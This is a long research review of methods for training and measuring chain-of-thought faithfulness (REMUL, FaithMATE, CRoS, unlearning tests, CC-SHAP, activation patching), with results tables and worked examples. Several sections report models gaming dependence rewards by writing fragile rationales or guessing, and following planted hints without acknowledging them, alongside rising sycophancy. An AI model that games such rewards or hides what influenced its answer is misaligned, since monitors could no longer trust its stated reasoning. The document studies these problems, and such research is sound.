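Training with only the listeners' reward lowered accuracy by 3.2 points for Qwen and 2.2 for Phi-4. The full REMUL method therefore adds a separate stage of supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers but not the rationales. With this stage, accuracy was 1.8 points higher than the untrained model's for Qwen and 1.5 points higher for Phi-4. REMUL was still less accurate than training only for correct answers, by 1.0 point for Qwen and about 1.5 for Phi-4.

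Training with a single reward that combined both aims gave worse results on both measures than no training. Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that the two aims conflict, while Yu and colleagues found that a combined reward kept accuracy about level. The weights given to the two aims may explain part of this difference. Sivakumaran and colleagues describe their combined reward as treating the aims equally, but the listeners could contribute up to nine points and a correct answer only three. In the CIR reward, a correct answer earns as much as the highest possible CIR.

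The two rewards also favour different rationales. A rationale that opens with its answer would probably earn all nine points from the listeners, but its CIR would be close to zero. In practice, REMUL did not make Qwen's answers easier to obtain from partial rationales, and Qwen's average dependence score on the early-answering test rose by 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlike a model taking that test, the listeners can continue reasoning, so a rationale can help them by setting out a clear method early without stating the result.

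## May 2026: whether a gain on one faithfulness measure carries over to others

Most earlier methods trained models using one way of disturbing a rationale and reported gains on that test or a similar one. Sun and colleagues tested what happens to other measures with FaithMATE, a procedure that trains a model to improve on one faithfulness measure at a time and then scores it on six. If all the measures captured the same property, training on any one should improve scores on the others.

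### Ranking a model's own rationales

FRODO's preference pairs set GPT-3's correct rationales against false or irrelevant ones from a large model. FaithMATE instead ranks rationales that the model wrote itself. For each question, the model writes a varied set C of rationales (apparently 40), and a measure F scores them all. The pair is then

w = the rationale in C with the highest F

l = the rationale in C with the lowest F

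SFT trains the model on w alone, while DPO trains it to prefer w to l, with β = 0.1. The ranking ignores whether a rationale leads to the right answer. After training towards F, the gain on a measure G is

δ(F, G) = G(r′) − G(r)

averaged over the test questions, where r is the original model's rationale and r′ the trained model's.

One question asks how we can see that fur colour is inherited, and the right option is that kittens look like their parents. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the two rationales below before and after training. Had both come from the same set of samples, they could have formed a pair like this:

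| Rationale | Early-answering score | Place in the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that parents pass fur colour on, then goes through the options | 0.00 | rejected |
| Goes through the options in order and finds that kittens fit best | 0.96 | preferred |

A score of 0.96 means that cutting the rationale short lowered the probability of the model's answer from at least 0.96 to at most 0.04. The DPO loss for this pair would start at 0.69. If training made the preferred text 20 times more probable and the rejected text 20 times less probable, the loss would drop to 0.44.

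The second rationale is no better reasoned than the first. Sun and colleagues note that the first is not logically wrong, but it states the decisive point before discussing the options. Like the CIR reward, this measure gives higher scores to rationales that determine the answer late.

### Unlearning a step

Four of the six measures are the perturbation tests from Lanham and colleagues. The fifth comes from Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. Because a model may still recall a fact deleted from its rationale, they try to remove the fact from the model's weights.

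They split the rationale into sentences and treat each one separately. Training lowers the probability of the sentence's content words by minimising

(2/β) log(1 + (p / p₀)^β)

where p is the probability the model now gives those words and p₀ the probability before. A second term keeps the model's predictions steady on steps from other questions' rationales. The researchers then ask the original question again, without any rationale. If the answer changes after they unlearn any one step, they count the rationale as faithful. Sun and colleagues use a graded version, the share of steps whose unlearning changes the answer, which runs from 0 to 1.

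Across four models and four sets of questions, Tutek and colleagues found that unlearning a step changed the answer for 22% to 71% of rationales. In 12 of the 16 pairings of model and question set, unlearning a step changed the answer more often than adding a mistake did. The models still gave the same answers to at least 94% of a sample of other questions, so the damage was fairly local. Answers changed more often the more thoroughly the models unlearned the steps. Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that the rationales were generally faithful, but collateral damage to related knowledge would produce the same pattern.

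This test measures whether the rationale states knowledge that the model relies on, which is closer to the question of honest reporting. It does not show whether an answer depends on the written text, because the model answers without seeing a rationale. A rationale written entirely after the fact could pass. The test also applies only to questions that the model answers the same way with and without a rationale, which are those where it least needs one. It suits facts better than calculation, since a model that unlearns "12" or "×" will get other problems wrong too. People's judgments of which steps supported the answer barely correlated with the scores, at 0.15.

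### Comparing what the answer and the rationale draw on

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, proposed the sixth measure, CC-SHAP. It estimates how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the rationale, then compares the two sets of estimates. It does this without editing the rationale or the weights.

The contributions are Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. The researchers mask random subsets of the input and record how much the probability of an output token changes when a given input token is present. They scale the contributions to each output token so that their absolute sizes sum to 1, then average over the output. If aⱼ is token j's contribution to the answer and bⱼ its contribution to the rationale, then

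CC-SHAP = Σ aⱼbⱼ / √(Σ aⱼ² · Σ bⱼ²)

CC-SHAP is 1 when the two lists are proportional and −1 when they are exactly opposed. Suppose an input consists of a professor's opinion, some facts and the options. If these contribute 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the answer but 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to the rationale, CC-SHAP is only 0.33. The measure could therefore detect a hint that swayed the answer but did not affect the rationale. It would miss the influence of the Stanford professor's opinion in the first section, which steered the rationale towards A without appearing in it, because that opinion would contribute heavily to both the answer and the rationale.

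Parcalabescu and Frank call CC-SHAP a measure of self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because a model could use the same input words in different ways for its answer and its explanation. Wang and colleagues, in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, found a similar gap inside models. When the internal features behind a direct answer and an answer after a rationale overlapped more than usual, the shared features had an above-median effect on the answer 54% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

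There is no ground truth for checking these measures on ordinary questions, so Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, built cases where they knew the right verdict. They changed the facts a model worked from, mainly through its prompt, so that one version treated Rihanna as a researcher and another treated her as a lawyer. Both versions should deny that Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons, and a sound measure should score each version's own reason higher than the other's. The seven measures they tried, including CC-SHAP and the four perturbation tests, often did no better than chance. Graded scores did better than yes-or-no verdicts, which supports FaithMATE's use of graded scores.

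### Sixty trained models

Sun and colleagues trained Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on OpenBookQA and on LogiQA. They used five faithfulness measures as training targets and kept CC-SHAP for evaluation only, because it takes a lot of compute. They trained each combination of model, dataset and target once with SFT and once with DPO, which gave 60 trained models, or 12 per target. The table shows how many of the 12 models trained on each target improved on each measure.

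| Trained on | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Paraphrasing | Filler tokens | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 12 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Adding mistakes | 8 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Paraphrasing | 10 | 7 | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| Filler tokens | 10 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Unlearning | 11 | 8 | 6 | 11 | 12 |

Training towards a perturbation test raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Sun and colleagues report that training towards the unlearning score improved scores on the perturbation tests and CC-SHAP in 47 of 55 cases. They conclude that unlearning is the more reliable target.

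That conclusion depends on excluding Llama's SFT run on LogiQA with unlearning as the target. The paper left this run out because its scores on the perturbation tests were exceptionally poor, but kept Llama's SFT runs for the other targets. With the run included, as in the table above, the count is 48 of 60, or 80%, slightly below the 83% in the other direction. Unlearning still has a smaller advantage, since training on it improved scores on the perturbation tests in 75% of cases, while training on one perturbation test improved scores on the others in 67%. On OpenBookQA, however, its average effect on the perturbation tests (0.007) was about half that of training on paraphrasing or filler tokens.

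A stronger argument against training directly on the unlearning score is the time it takes to compute. On one GPU, it took 20 minutes per item, compared with 0.04 seconds for the filler-token test. Scoring 40 rationales for a single question by unlearning would take more than 13 hours. Training on the filler-token test raised the unlearning score by about four fifths as much as training on that score directly, so the filler-token test looks like the sensible target even for someone who cares most about unlearning.

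The two families of measure seem to agree somewhat. The rationale that scored highest on a perturbation test was also the top choice for unlearning in 15% to 25% of cases, compared with the 2.5% expected from picking one of 40 at random. But when Sun and colleagues listed the 20 rationales that had improved most on each measure, the unlearning list shared at most three with any other list.

CC-SHAP rose in 54 of the 60 models, usually by 0.01 to 0.05. It had little room to rise, since Llama's score on LogiQA was already 0.98. One reported gain probably has a misplaced decimal point, because it would take Gemma's score above the maximum of 1.

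Earlier work had found less transfer between measures of this kind. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), Admoni and colleagues used DPO to make explanations draw on the same input words as the answers, with two methods of scoring how much each word contributed. The gains carried over to new subjects without loss of accuracy, but training on one method's scores did not improve the other's. If one measure of an idea can improve without another measure of the same idea improving, the small rises in CC-SHAP deserve some caution.

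### Sensitivity to edits and invariance to rewording

The weakest result in the table is that training on adding mistakes worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, including all six on OpenBookQA.

Paraphrasing is the only perturbation test that rewards a model for keeping its answer. Consider how three hypothetical models would do:

| What the model does | Adding mistakes | Paraphrasing |
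|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rationale | fails | passes |
| Reacts to any change in the wording | passes | fails |
| Follows the meaning | passes | passes |

Training on adding mistakes alone rewards the second model as much as the third. In FaithMATE, the mistake is one word swapped for its opposite, so a model can score well by becoming sensitive to individual words, whereas paraphrasing changes many words at once. Training on paraphrasing alone doesn't distinguish the third model from the first. In Parcalabescu and Frank's tests on three tasks, GPT-2, an old and weak model, passed paraphrasing at least 98% of the time and adding mistakes at most 1% of the time, because it hardly ever changed its answer.

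The two demands are compatible, but training on one can easily damage the other. The CSR paper reports improvement on both. Sun and colleagues suggest that stability under rewording is the more basic skill and supports sensitivity, while training for sensitivity can harm stability. Their results only partly support this. Models trained on paraphrasing usually improved on the early-answering and filler-token tests, but they improved on the adding-mistakes test in only 7 of 12 cases.

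Paraphrases that changed the meaning of the text could also have caused the conflict. Sun and colleagues read ten of the affected rationales and found that the paraphrases generally preserved the meaning.

### Small gains, and larger ones from merging

Averaged over all the measures, DPO raised scores by 0.020 and SFT by 0.013. The perturbation scores and CC-SHAP run from −1 to 1, so these gains are about 1% of the scale or less. On a perturbation test, a gain of 0.020 means that the edit lowers the original answer's probability by two percentage points more than it did before training.

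Some gains were larger relative to the starting score. Qwen's early-answering score on OpenBookQA rose from 0.026 to 0.081 after DPO training on that measure. Sun and colleagues computed confidence intervals for two of the six pairings of model and dataset. In each, 43 of 50 intervals excluded zero, but some of those were for declines. The intervals come from resampling the test questions, so they don't cover variation between training runs.

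DPO was also more dependable, improving the measure it targeted in 29 of 30 cases, compared with 26 for SFT. Three of SFT's four failures were on the adding-mistakes measure, where training on the rationales most sensitive to mistakes made the model less sensitive to them in three of six runs. Sun and colleagues attribute DPO's advantage to the contrast with low-scoring rationales, which SFT doesn't use.

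Merging separately trained models had a much bigger effect. The researchers subtracted the original weights from each trained model's weights, then added two of these differences to the original weights. The table shows Llama's scores on OpenBookQA. For paraphrasing, the best score is zero.

| Llama3.1-8B | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Filler tokens | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
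| Trained on early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Trained on filler tokens | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Both merged | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 |

The merged model's gain on early answering is more than three times the sum of the two separate gains. Sun and colleagues see this as synergy between the two objectives. It could also result from moving further from the original model, since the two sets of changes point in similar directions. Scaling up one model's changes by the same amount would distinguish between these explanations. Sun and colleagues report only faithfulness scores for the merged models, so any loss of accuracy is unknown.

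Scores on the paraphrasing measure got worse in all 18 merges across the three models, even in the nine that included a model trained on paraphrasing. This is the clearest evidence that sensitivity and stability conflict. Small gains in sensitivity sometimes left stability intact, but every large gain reduced it.

### Accuracy, and reasons that fit a wrong answer

Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose in all 30 trained models, by an average of 7.8 points with SFT and 6.3 with DPO. Accuracy on LogiQA rose in 17 of the 30, with average gains of less than 0.1 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that LogiQA was harder for these models, which answered 46% to 62% of its questions correctly before training.

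The accuracy gains on OpenBookQA could well have come from fine-tuning itself. SFT raised accuracy more than DPO did but improved faithfulness less. If faithfulness were driving accuracy, one would expect the opposite. Gemma's gains with SFT were also nearly identical, between 2.6 and 3.4 points, whichever measure was used to select the rationales. Practice at writing rationales in the expected form would explain both results. Training on randomly selected rationales would test this, but Sun and colleagues report no such control.

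Qwen's accuracy reportedly rose from 79% to 99% with DPO on early answering, but elsewhere in the same paper the untrained model's accuracy is about 89%. If the 79% figure is too low, every gain measured from it is inflated.

One of their examples shows why accuracy needs to be checked separately. A question asks which wheel would stop a car quickest. Before training, Qwen wrote that dry brake pads give the most friction, then chose the wheel with wet ones. After training, it chose the wet pads again but wrote that water increases friction by acting "as a bonding agent". Training had removed the contradiction by making the reasoning wrong too, and the example's early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. Of the 15 rationales with the largest gains on more than one perturbation test, four led to wrong answers.

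Other large gains came from removing redundant text. This was the main change in eight rationales that improved greatly on the adding-mistakes measure and on no other, and it cut their average length from 899 characters to 730. With less repetition, a single altered word has more influence.

### Patching activations

All of these scores come from observing the model's answers, except for the unlearning test, which alters the weights. Activation patching checks more directly whether the computation passes through the rationale. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies some internal activations from one run into the other, and observes the effect on the answer.

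Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, turn this into a mediation index. They run a model with and without a rationale. At one layer, they overwrite the activations at the rationale's tokens with activations from the run without it, and record the drop D(rationale) in the log-probability of a reference answer. They then do the same at an equal number of random tokens elsewhere, which gives D(control). The index is

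max(0, D(rationale) − D(control)) / (D(rationale) + D(control))

or zero if both drops are tiny. With drops of 0.6 and 0.2, it would be 0.5. A high index means that the answer relies on the rationale's tokens more than on others at that layer.

On 20 questions from StrategyQA, the index averaged over layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.007 for the much larger Phi-4 and zero for Qwen3-4B. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues infer that training for reasoning increases reliance on the rationale and that size alone does not. The evidence is thin, partly because the "rationales" were facts and sub-questions supplied with the dataset, not text the models wrote. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the prompt contained only an instruction to think step by step, so an index near zero there is not evidence about reasoning. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also acknowledge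 that a low index in a late layer may mean the model has already moved the rationale's information elsewhere.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, found a very different result for the same Qwen3-4B. Their models followed chains of two to six made-up facts and wrote down each intermediate name. The researchers replaced the activations behind one of these names with activations for another name that should lead to a known final answer. The model gave that answer in 77% of cases, compared with 11% when they patched a random position. A model can evidently rely heavily on its rationale when it has to look something up step by step, but very little when it gets background facts for a yes-or-no question.

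They also edited the written name in the same items, which changed the answer to the predicted one 88% of the time. They conclude that text edits overstate how much a model relies on its reasoning. But some of the difference may come from incomplete patching, because even patching the underlying fact in the question worked only 83% of the time. The gap was widest on the shortest chains, at 20 points.

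Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, copied activations from a run with a rationale into one without. In a model with half a billion parameters, copying the output of one attention head at a time had no meaningful effect, but copying many together moved the answer towards the one given after reasoning. This suggests that information from a rationale is spread across many components, so patching only a few could easily miss it.

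None of these researchers tested a model trained to make its answers depend on its rationales, and there appears to be no published patching test of one. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues leave how training affects reliance to future work. The version of the test with a known target answer would be especially informative for CSR, since it could show whether the model follows an altered step or merely reacts to a false equation.

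## October 2026: what causality rewards taught models, and scrambling the steps instead

Strong training for sensitivity to edits seems to have side effects, judging by Sun and colleagues' merged models. The paper on CRoS (Causality Reward on Scrambled CoTs) looks for them in reinforcement learning and proposes a reward meant to avoid them.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (not the Yu and colleagues who devised CIR) note that cutting a rationale short removes information, and planting a mistake adds false information. If the answer then changes, the model may have been following the reasoning, or it may just have lost a number it was going to copy. In training, a model can exploit this ambiguity to earn the reward by writing rationales that edits easily disrupt.

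The tests used Gemma-3-4B, an open-weight model from Google, and two kinds of puzzle from Reasoning Gym. AIW puzzles involve counting siblings, friends and colleagues, and Survo puzzles involve filling gaps in a number grid so that the rows and columns add up. Every trained version of the model earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0.2 for the right format. Some versions could also earn a reward for dependence, but only when the answer was correct.

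### Rationales that break easily

To compute the early-answering reward, the model is given only the first 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of a rationale's steps and asked for an answer each time. The reward is the share of these cuts that change the answer. Like CIR, it favours rationales that reach the answer late. A rationale that reaches its answer 60% of the way through and then checks it scores 0.6, because the answer changes at three of the five cuts. A rationale that contains nothing useful before a last line stating the answer can score 1, so the reward discourages checking.

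Training with the early-answering reward cut the average rationale to 350 tokens, and training with CIR cut it to 316. The average was 1,331 before any training and 1,890 after training with a reward for correct answers alone (the outcome reward). Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, rated 41% of the steps as informative after early-answering training and 31% after CIR training, compared with 52% for the outcome reward. Only 27% of the rationales after early-answering training and 30% after CIR training explicitly derived their answers. Yu, Chen and colleagues suspect that the models learned to leave out useful information so that they would have to guess the answer, since almost any cut to the rationale can change a guess. Giving the reward only for correct answers limits this, because most guesses are wrong, but a lucky guess still gets a higher reward than a careful derivation.

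Training can shorten rationales and still improve accuracy. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) shortened responses by up to 62% on average and raised average accuracy on maths by up to 8.4 points. They score a step by unlearning it and measuring how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. Because this is slow, they scored 1,000 rationales in advance and trained a second model to predict which steps matter. Training then gives less credit to unimportant steps. The drop to 316 tokens under CIR is a bad sign mainly because the share of informative steps also fell.

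For the adding-mistakes reward, a frozen copy of Gemma writes a wrong conclusion into the rationale at each of five points, and the model in training continues from there. The score is the share of continuations that end in a different answer, so a model that recovers from the error gets no reward. After this training, 12% of rationales contained self-correction, compared with 18% for the outcome reward. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%. The self-correction count relied on keywords such as "wait" and could have missed some, but a change of phrasing is unlikely to explain the drop on Countdown.

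These results give some evidence for the concern about LIFT, which discards examples where the model corrects a planted error. Cutting rationales short may also discourage the model from reconsidering. Sivakumaran and colleagues counted phrases such as "Hold on" and concluded that REMUL, their reward from listeners, made rationales more linear.

### Scoring a scrambled rationale

CRoS changes the order of the steps and leaves their wording alone. It works as follows:

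1. **Split.** Each non-empty line of the rationale counts as one step. CRoS leaves out rationales with fewer than four.
2. **Scramble.** It draws random orders until it has two that differ enough from the original.
3. **Score.** A frozen copy of the model from before training reads the question with each version of the rationale. The score is the fall in its log-probability for the original answer.
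4. **Rank.** Among the samples for one question, CRoS ranks those with correct answers by their scores and turns the ranks into rewards.

Step 2 measures the difference between two orders with Kendall's tau, a standard statistic that compares every pair of steps:

τ = (pairs still in order − pairs reversed) / (number of pairs)

It is 1 for the original order and −1 for the exact reverse, and CRoS accepts an order if τ is at most 0.3. Take this rationale for the question about leftover rolls:

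1. There are 3 trays of 12 rolls.
2. 3 × 12 = 36.
3. People ate 6 rolls.
4. 36 − 6 = 30.

Suppose the random order is 3, 1, 4, 2. Of the six pairs, three are still in order (3 before 4, 1 before 4, 1 before 2) and three are reversed (3 before 1, 3 before 2, 4 before 2). So τ = (3 − 3) / 6 = 0, and CRoS accepts the order. Swapping only the first two lines would reverse one pair and give τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67, so CRoS would reject that order as too close to the original.

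The scrambled version ends in "3 × 12 = 36", so the frozen model may now lean towards 36. The score is

F = ℓ(original) − average of ℓ(scrambled)

where ℓ is the log-probability of the original answer, averaged over its tokens. If 30 has a probability of 0.9 after the original rationale and 0.3 and 0.6 after the two scrambled ones, F = −0.11 + 0.86 = 0.75.

The ranks, counted from the lowest score up, become rewards through

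ρ = 2 (rank − 1) / (number of correct samples − 1) − 1

CRoS multiplies ρ by a weight λ of 0.3. Here is a group with four correct samples and invented scores:

| F | Rank | ρ | CRoS reward | Total with answer and format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.40 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 2 | −0.33 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| −0.10 | 1 | −1 | −0.3 | 0.9 |

A wrong answer earns at most 0.2, so it can't score higher than a correct one. This removes a problem with the CIR reward as originally used, which could make a wrong answer more likely just because its rationale had a high CIR. CRoS also takes little compute, since the frozen model only reads three versions of each correct rationale and generates no text.

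Yu, Chen and colleagues use ranks instead of raw scores because the size of F varies between questions with the frozen model's confidence. With λ = 1, average accuracy on unseen puzzles was 39.8% with ranks and 34.5% with raw scores, compared with 38.0% for the outcome reward.

But ranking also discards the size of the differences between scores. The rewards in the table would be the same if the four scores were 0.004, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001. The effect is strongest when all eight samples for a question are correct. The outcome reward then provides no training signal, while with CRoS, GRPO's scaling cancels out λ and gives the top and bottom samples advantages of about +1.5 and −1.5. Which correct rationales become more likely then depends on a score based on two random orders, so some of them must be favored almost by chance.

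### Accuracy on familiar and unseen puzzles

The familiar puzzles in the table are new AIW and Survo problems. The unseen ones come from five other sets, including Countdown and puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on familiar puzzles, then on unseen ones.

| Reward | Easy | Medium-easy | Medium-hard | Hard | Default difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
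| No training | 18.0 / 44.0 | 9.0 / 34.4 | 1.5 / 22.4 | 2.0 / 18.8 | 2.0 / 37.0 |
| Outcome | 78.5 / 55.6 | 59.5 / 42.8 | 32.5 / 30.8 | 29.5 / 18.8 | 34.5 / 41.8 |
| Early answering | 85.5 / 43.8 | 47.5 / 30.2 | 33.0 / 26.6 | 29.5 / 21.2 | 33.0 / 34.2 |
| CIR | 81.0 / 41.4 | 52.0 / 32.8 | 32.5 / 26.8 | 31.0 / 15.8 | 32.5 / 34.2 |
| Adding mistakes | 80.0 / 52.4 | 56.0 / 40.8 | 33.0 / 32.2 | 28.5 / 15.2 | 34.5 / 43.0 |
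| SR | 81.5 / 52.2 | 42.0 / 39.8 | 27.5 / 32.2 | 26.5 / 20.6 | 31.0 / 43.8 |
| CRoS | 82.0 / 56.8 | 54.5 / 44.2 | 33.5 / 36.6 | 31.5 / 22.2 | 34.5 / 46.8 |

Yu, Chen and colleagues stress that CRoS did best on the two harder levels of the familiar puzzles. The accuracies there are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 test questions per level. If so, CRoS beat its closest rival by one question at each level.

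On unseen puzzles, CRoS came first at every level with 100 questions per set, but its lead shrank with 500. Its advantage over the outcome reward fell from 5.0 points to 1.3 at default difficulty, and from 3.3 to 1.7 on average across all five levels. In the larger test, the outcome reward did slightly better on medium-hard puzzles, while CRoS kept a clear lead on the hardest ones, 23.2% to 19.1%.

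The lead on hard puzzles would make sense if models need their rationales more there. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) found something similar in models without such training. It corrupted one step of a correct rationale and had Gemma-2-9B continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on the harder BIG-Bench Hard. But with Gemma-3-12B, CRoS lost to the outcome reward on the hardest puzzles (32.6% compared with 34.0%), although it won on average (53.6% compared with 50.6%).

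The gain also depended on the training puzzles. CRoS beat the outcome reward by 5.8 points at default difficulty after training on Survo alone, but by only 0.2 after training on five kinds of game. Each result appears to come from a single training run, so gaps of a point or two are weak evidence.

### Correct answers with correct reasoning

CoT-Pass@K is the chance that at least one of K sampled responses has both a correct answer and correct reasoning, as judged by another model. Pass@K requires only the correct answer. On the unseen puzzles, CRoS had the highest CoT-Pass@K for every K from 1 to 128. It averaged 43.4%, compared with 41.4% for the outcome reward and 39.2% before training.

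Yu, Chen and colleagues take this as evidence of better reasoning. For single responses, though, the whole gain could come from accuracy:

| Reward | Correct answer | Correct answer and reasoning | Share of correct answers with correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.0 | 15.3 | 42.5 |
| Outcome | 44.2 | 18.8 | 42.5 |
| CRoS | 45.8 | 19.4 | 42.4 |

A correct answer from the CRoS model was no more likely to rest on sound reasoning than one from the untrained model. The run on five kinds of game supports the paper's claim better. The CRoS model and the model trained with the outcome reward were almost equally accurate, but 19.4% of the CRoS model's single responses had both a correct answer and correct reasoning, compared with 15.8% for the other model.

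### Hints the model admits to using

CRoS training involves no hints, so the hint tests can show whether training on edited rationales also makes models report more honestly. Yu, Chen and colleagues planted wrong answers as hints in 27 kinds of puzzle, for example by attributing one to a Stanford professor or hiding it in metadata. They counted only cases in which a model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the hinted answer with it.

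The CRoS model acknowledged the hint in 34.0% of these cases, compared with 20.2% for the untrained model and 18.8% for the model trained with the outcome reward. The judging model sometimes counted vague phrases such as "the provided information" as acknowledgments. When the researchers required an explicit mention of the hint's source, the figures were 26.0%, 12.1% and 13.3%, so the gain isn't just due to lenient judging.

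One question asks for the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips. The metadata gives 0.24609375, which is wrong. The model trained on adding mistakes writes out the right multiplication but gives the metadata's figure as the result. The CRoS model works out the correct 0.234375, writes that the metadata has a different answer, looks for a rounding error and then gives the metadata's answer anyway. Both models answer wrongly, but the CRoS model's rationale is a much better guide to where its answer came from.

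Yu, Chen and colleagues argue that a model that relies more on its rationale is more likely to mention a hint there. But a hint can influence a rationale without appearing in it, as in the professor example, and every other dependence reward made models less likely to acknowledge the hint. Length explains only part of the difference in acknowledgment. A 316-token rationale has little room to mention a hint, but the outcome reward produced rationales about as long as CRoS did.

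Another possibility is that CRoS favours rationales that switch answers late. The coin-flip rationale contains two candidate answers, and the order of the lines shows which one the model chose. Scrambling the lines should lower the frozen model's confidence, which raises the score. A model trained on such scores might write more passages such as "I get this, but the metadata gives that". Nobody has tested this. If it is true, the gain in honesty came from a writing habit rather than from greater reliance on the rationale.

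### More sycophancy and fewer refusals

Sycophancy here means going along with the hinted answer. The last three columns of the table give, for three collections, the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer. All figures are percentages.

| Reward | Hint acknowledgment | Sycophancy | Declined, AbstentionBench | Declined, Impossible Test | Declined, SelfAware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
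| No training | 20.2 | 10.6 | 70.2 | 11.3 | 51.3 |
| Outcome | 18.8 | 13.9 | 68.7 | 7.6 | 50.7 |
| Early answering | 4.8 | 15.4 | 67.8 | 7.0 | 48.6 |
| CIR | 10.7 | 19.1 | 67.1 | 5.8 | 46.1 |
| Adding mistakes | 16.1 | 15.9 | 68.0 | 6.7 | 48.8 |
| SR | 13.3 | 10.6 | 68.7 | 5.4 | 50.5 |
| CRoS | 34.0 | 21.8 | 64.9 | 4.0 | 47.1 |

CRoS doubled sycophancy, from 10.6% to 21.8%. This affects how the acknowledgment rates should be read, because they cover only the cases in which the hint worked. Multiplying the averages suggests that the model followed a hint without acknowledging it about 8.5% of the time before training, 11.3% with the outcome reward and 14.4% with CRoS. These estimates are rough because both rates vary between kinds of hint. Someone monitoring the CRoS model would probably encounter more unacknowledged influence than before training, even though the model is more likely to acknowledge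 a hint when it follows one.

CST avoided most of this trade-off, since its reward could be set to keep reliance on cues roughly constant.

Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that these drawbacks may be inherent in any reward that accurately measures dependence. If a model's answer depends on its rationale, it will follow whatever the rationale says, even when that is a hinted answer or an answer to an unanswerable question. The results partly fit this explanation, because early answering, CIR and adding mistakes also raised sycophancy. But they did so without making rationales more informative, so something else about these rewards may be the cause.

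Some of the drop in refusals occurred because all the training puzzles had answers, so refusing never earned a reward. The outcome reward alone lowered refusals on the Impossible Test from 11.3% to 7.6%. Adding unanswerable puzzles to the training, with a reward for refusing them, could show how much of the remaining drop comes from CRoS itself.

### Two verdicts on the CIR reward

In April, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues reported that adding CIR to the reward left final accuracy about the same. In October, a CIR reward left Gemma less accurate on unseen puzzles than it had been before training. The two experiments differed in many ways:

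| | April | October |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
| Training tasks | Reasoning Gym tasks on which the model started with some success | AIW and Survo, on which it started at 2% |
| Accuracy measured on | The tasks used in training | The tasks used in training and five unseen sets |
| Limit on length | 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 4,096 tokens of response |
| Answers that earn the CIR reward | All | Correct ones only |
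| Scoring model | The model in training for CIR, GPT-4o mini for SR | A frozen Gemma-3-4B for SR |

The April and October results disagree much less on the tasks used in training. In October, the CIR model solved 45.8% of these puzzles, averaged over the five difficulty levels, and the outcome model solved 46.9%, which is close to the April result. The damage appeared on unseen puzzles, which the April experiments didn't include.

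Even there, the result depended on the training data. After training on Survo alone, the CIR model reached 43.4% on unseen puzzles at default difficulty, compared with 39.2% for the outcome reward. Adding AIW puzzles to the training data lowered its accuracy to 34.2%. The answers to AIW puzzles are mostly small whole numbers, so a model can often guess them, and a truncation reward favours guessing. The April team had avoided tasks with few possible answers. Guessing could explain the drop, although the October experiments don't isolate its effect.

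In Jia and Mu's experiments on untrained models, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation they could explain in how often an error led to a wrong answer, while the kind of edit accounted for 0.8%. A reward based on edits could therefore have a strong effect on a model in one task and almost none in another.

The form of the reward explains part of why CIR did worse than CRoS. In the main comparison, CRoS used ranks and a weight of 0.3, while CIR used raw scores and a weight of 1. Averaged over all difficulty levels, CIR scored 30.2% on unseen puzzles and CRoS scored 41.3%. When Yu, Chen and colleagues switched CIR to ranks and a weight of 0.3, its average rose to 34.1%, which closed about a third of the gap but was still below the outcome reward's 38.0%.

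The two teams also found opposite links between CIR and length. In April, tasks with longer rationales tended to have higher CIR, with a correlation of 0.7 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. In October, rewarding CIR made rationales much shorter. These results are compatible, because tasks with longer rationales can have higher CIR even if the easiest way for a model to raise its CIR on a given task is to write less. The April limit of 1,024 tokens also left less room for rationales to shrink.

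### Sound reasoning in any order

CRoS assumes that a rationale the model relies on should stop working when its steps are out of order, but some good reasoning still works when reordered. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) treats a solution as a graph in which an arrow from one step to another means that the second uses the first's result. Any order is equally valid if each step comes after the steps whose results it uses.

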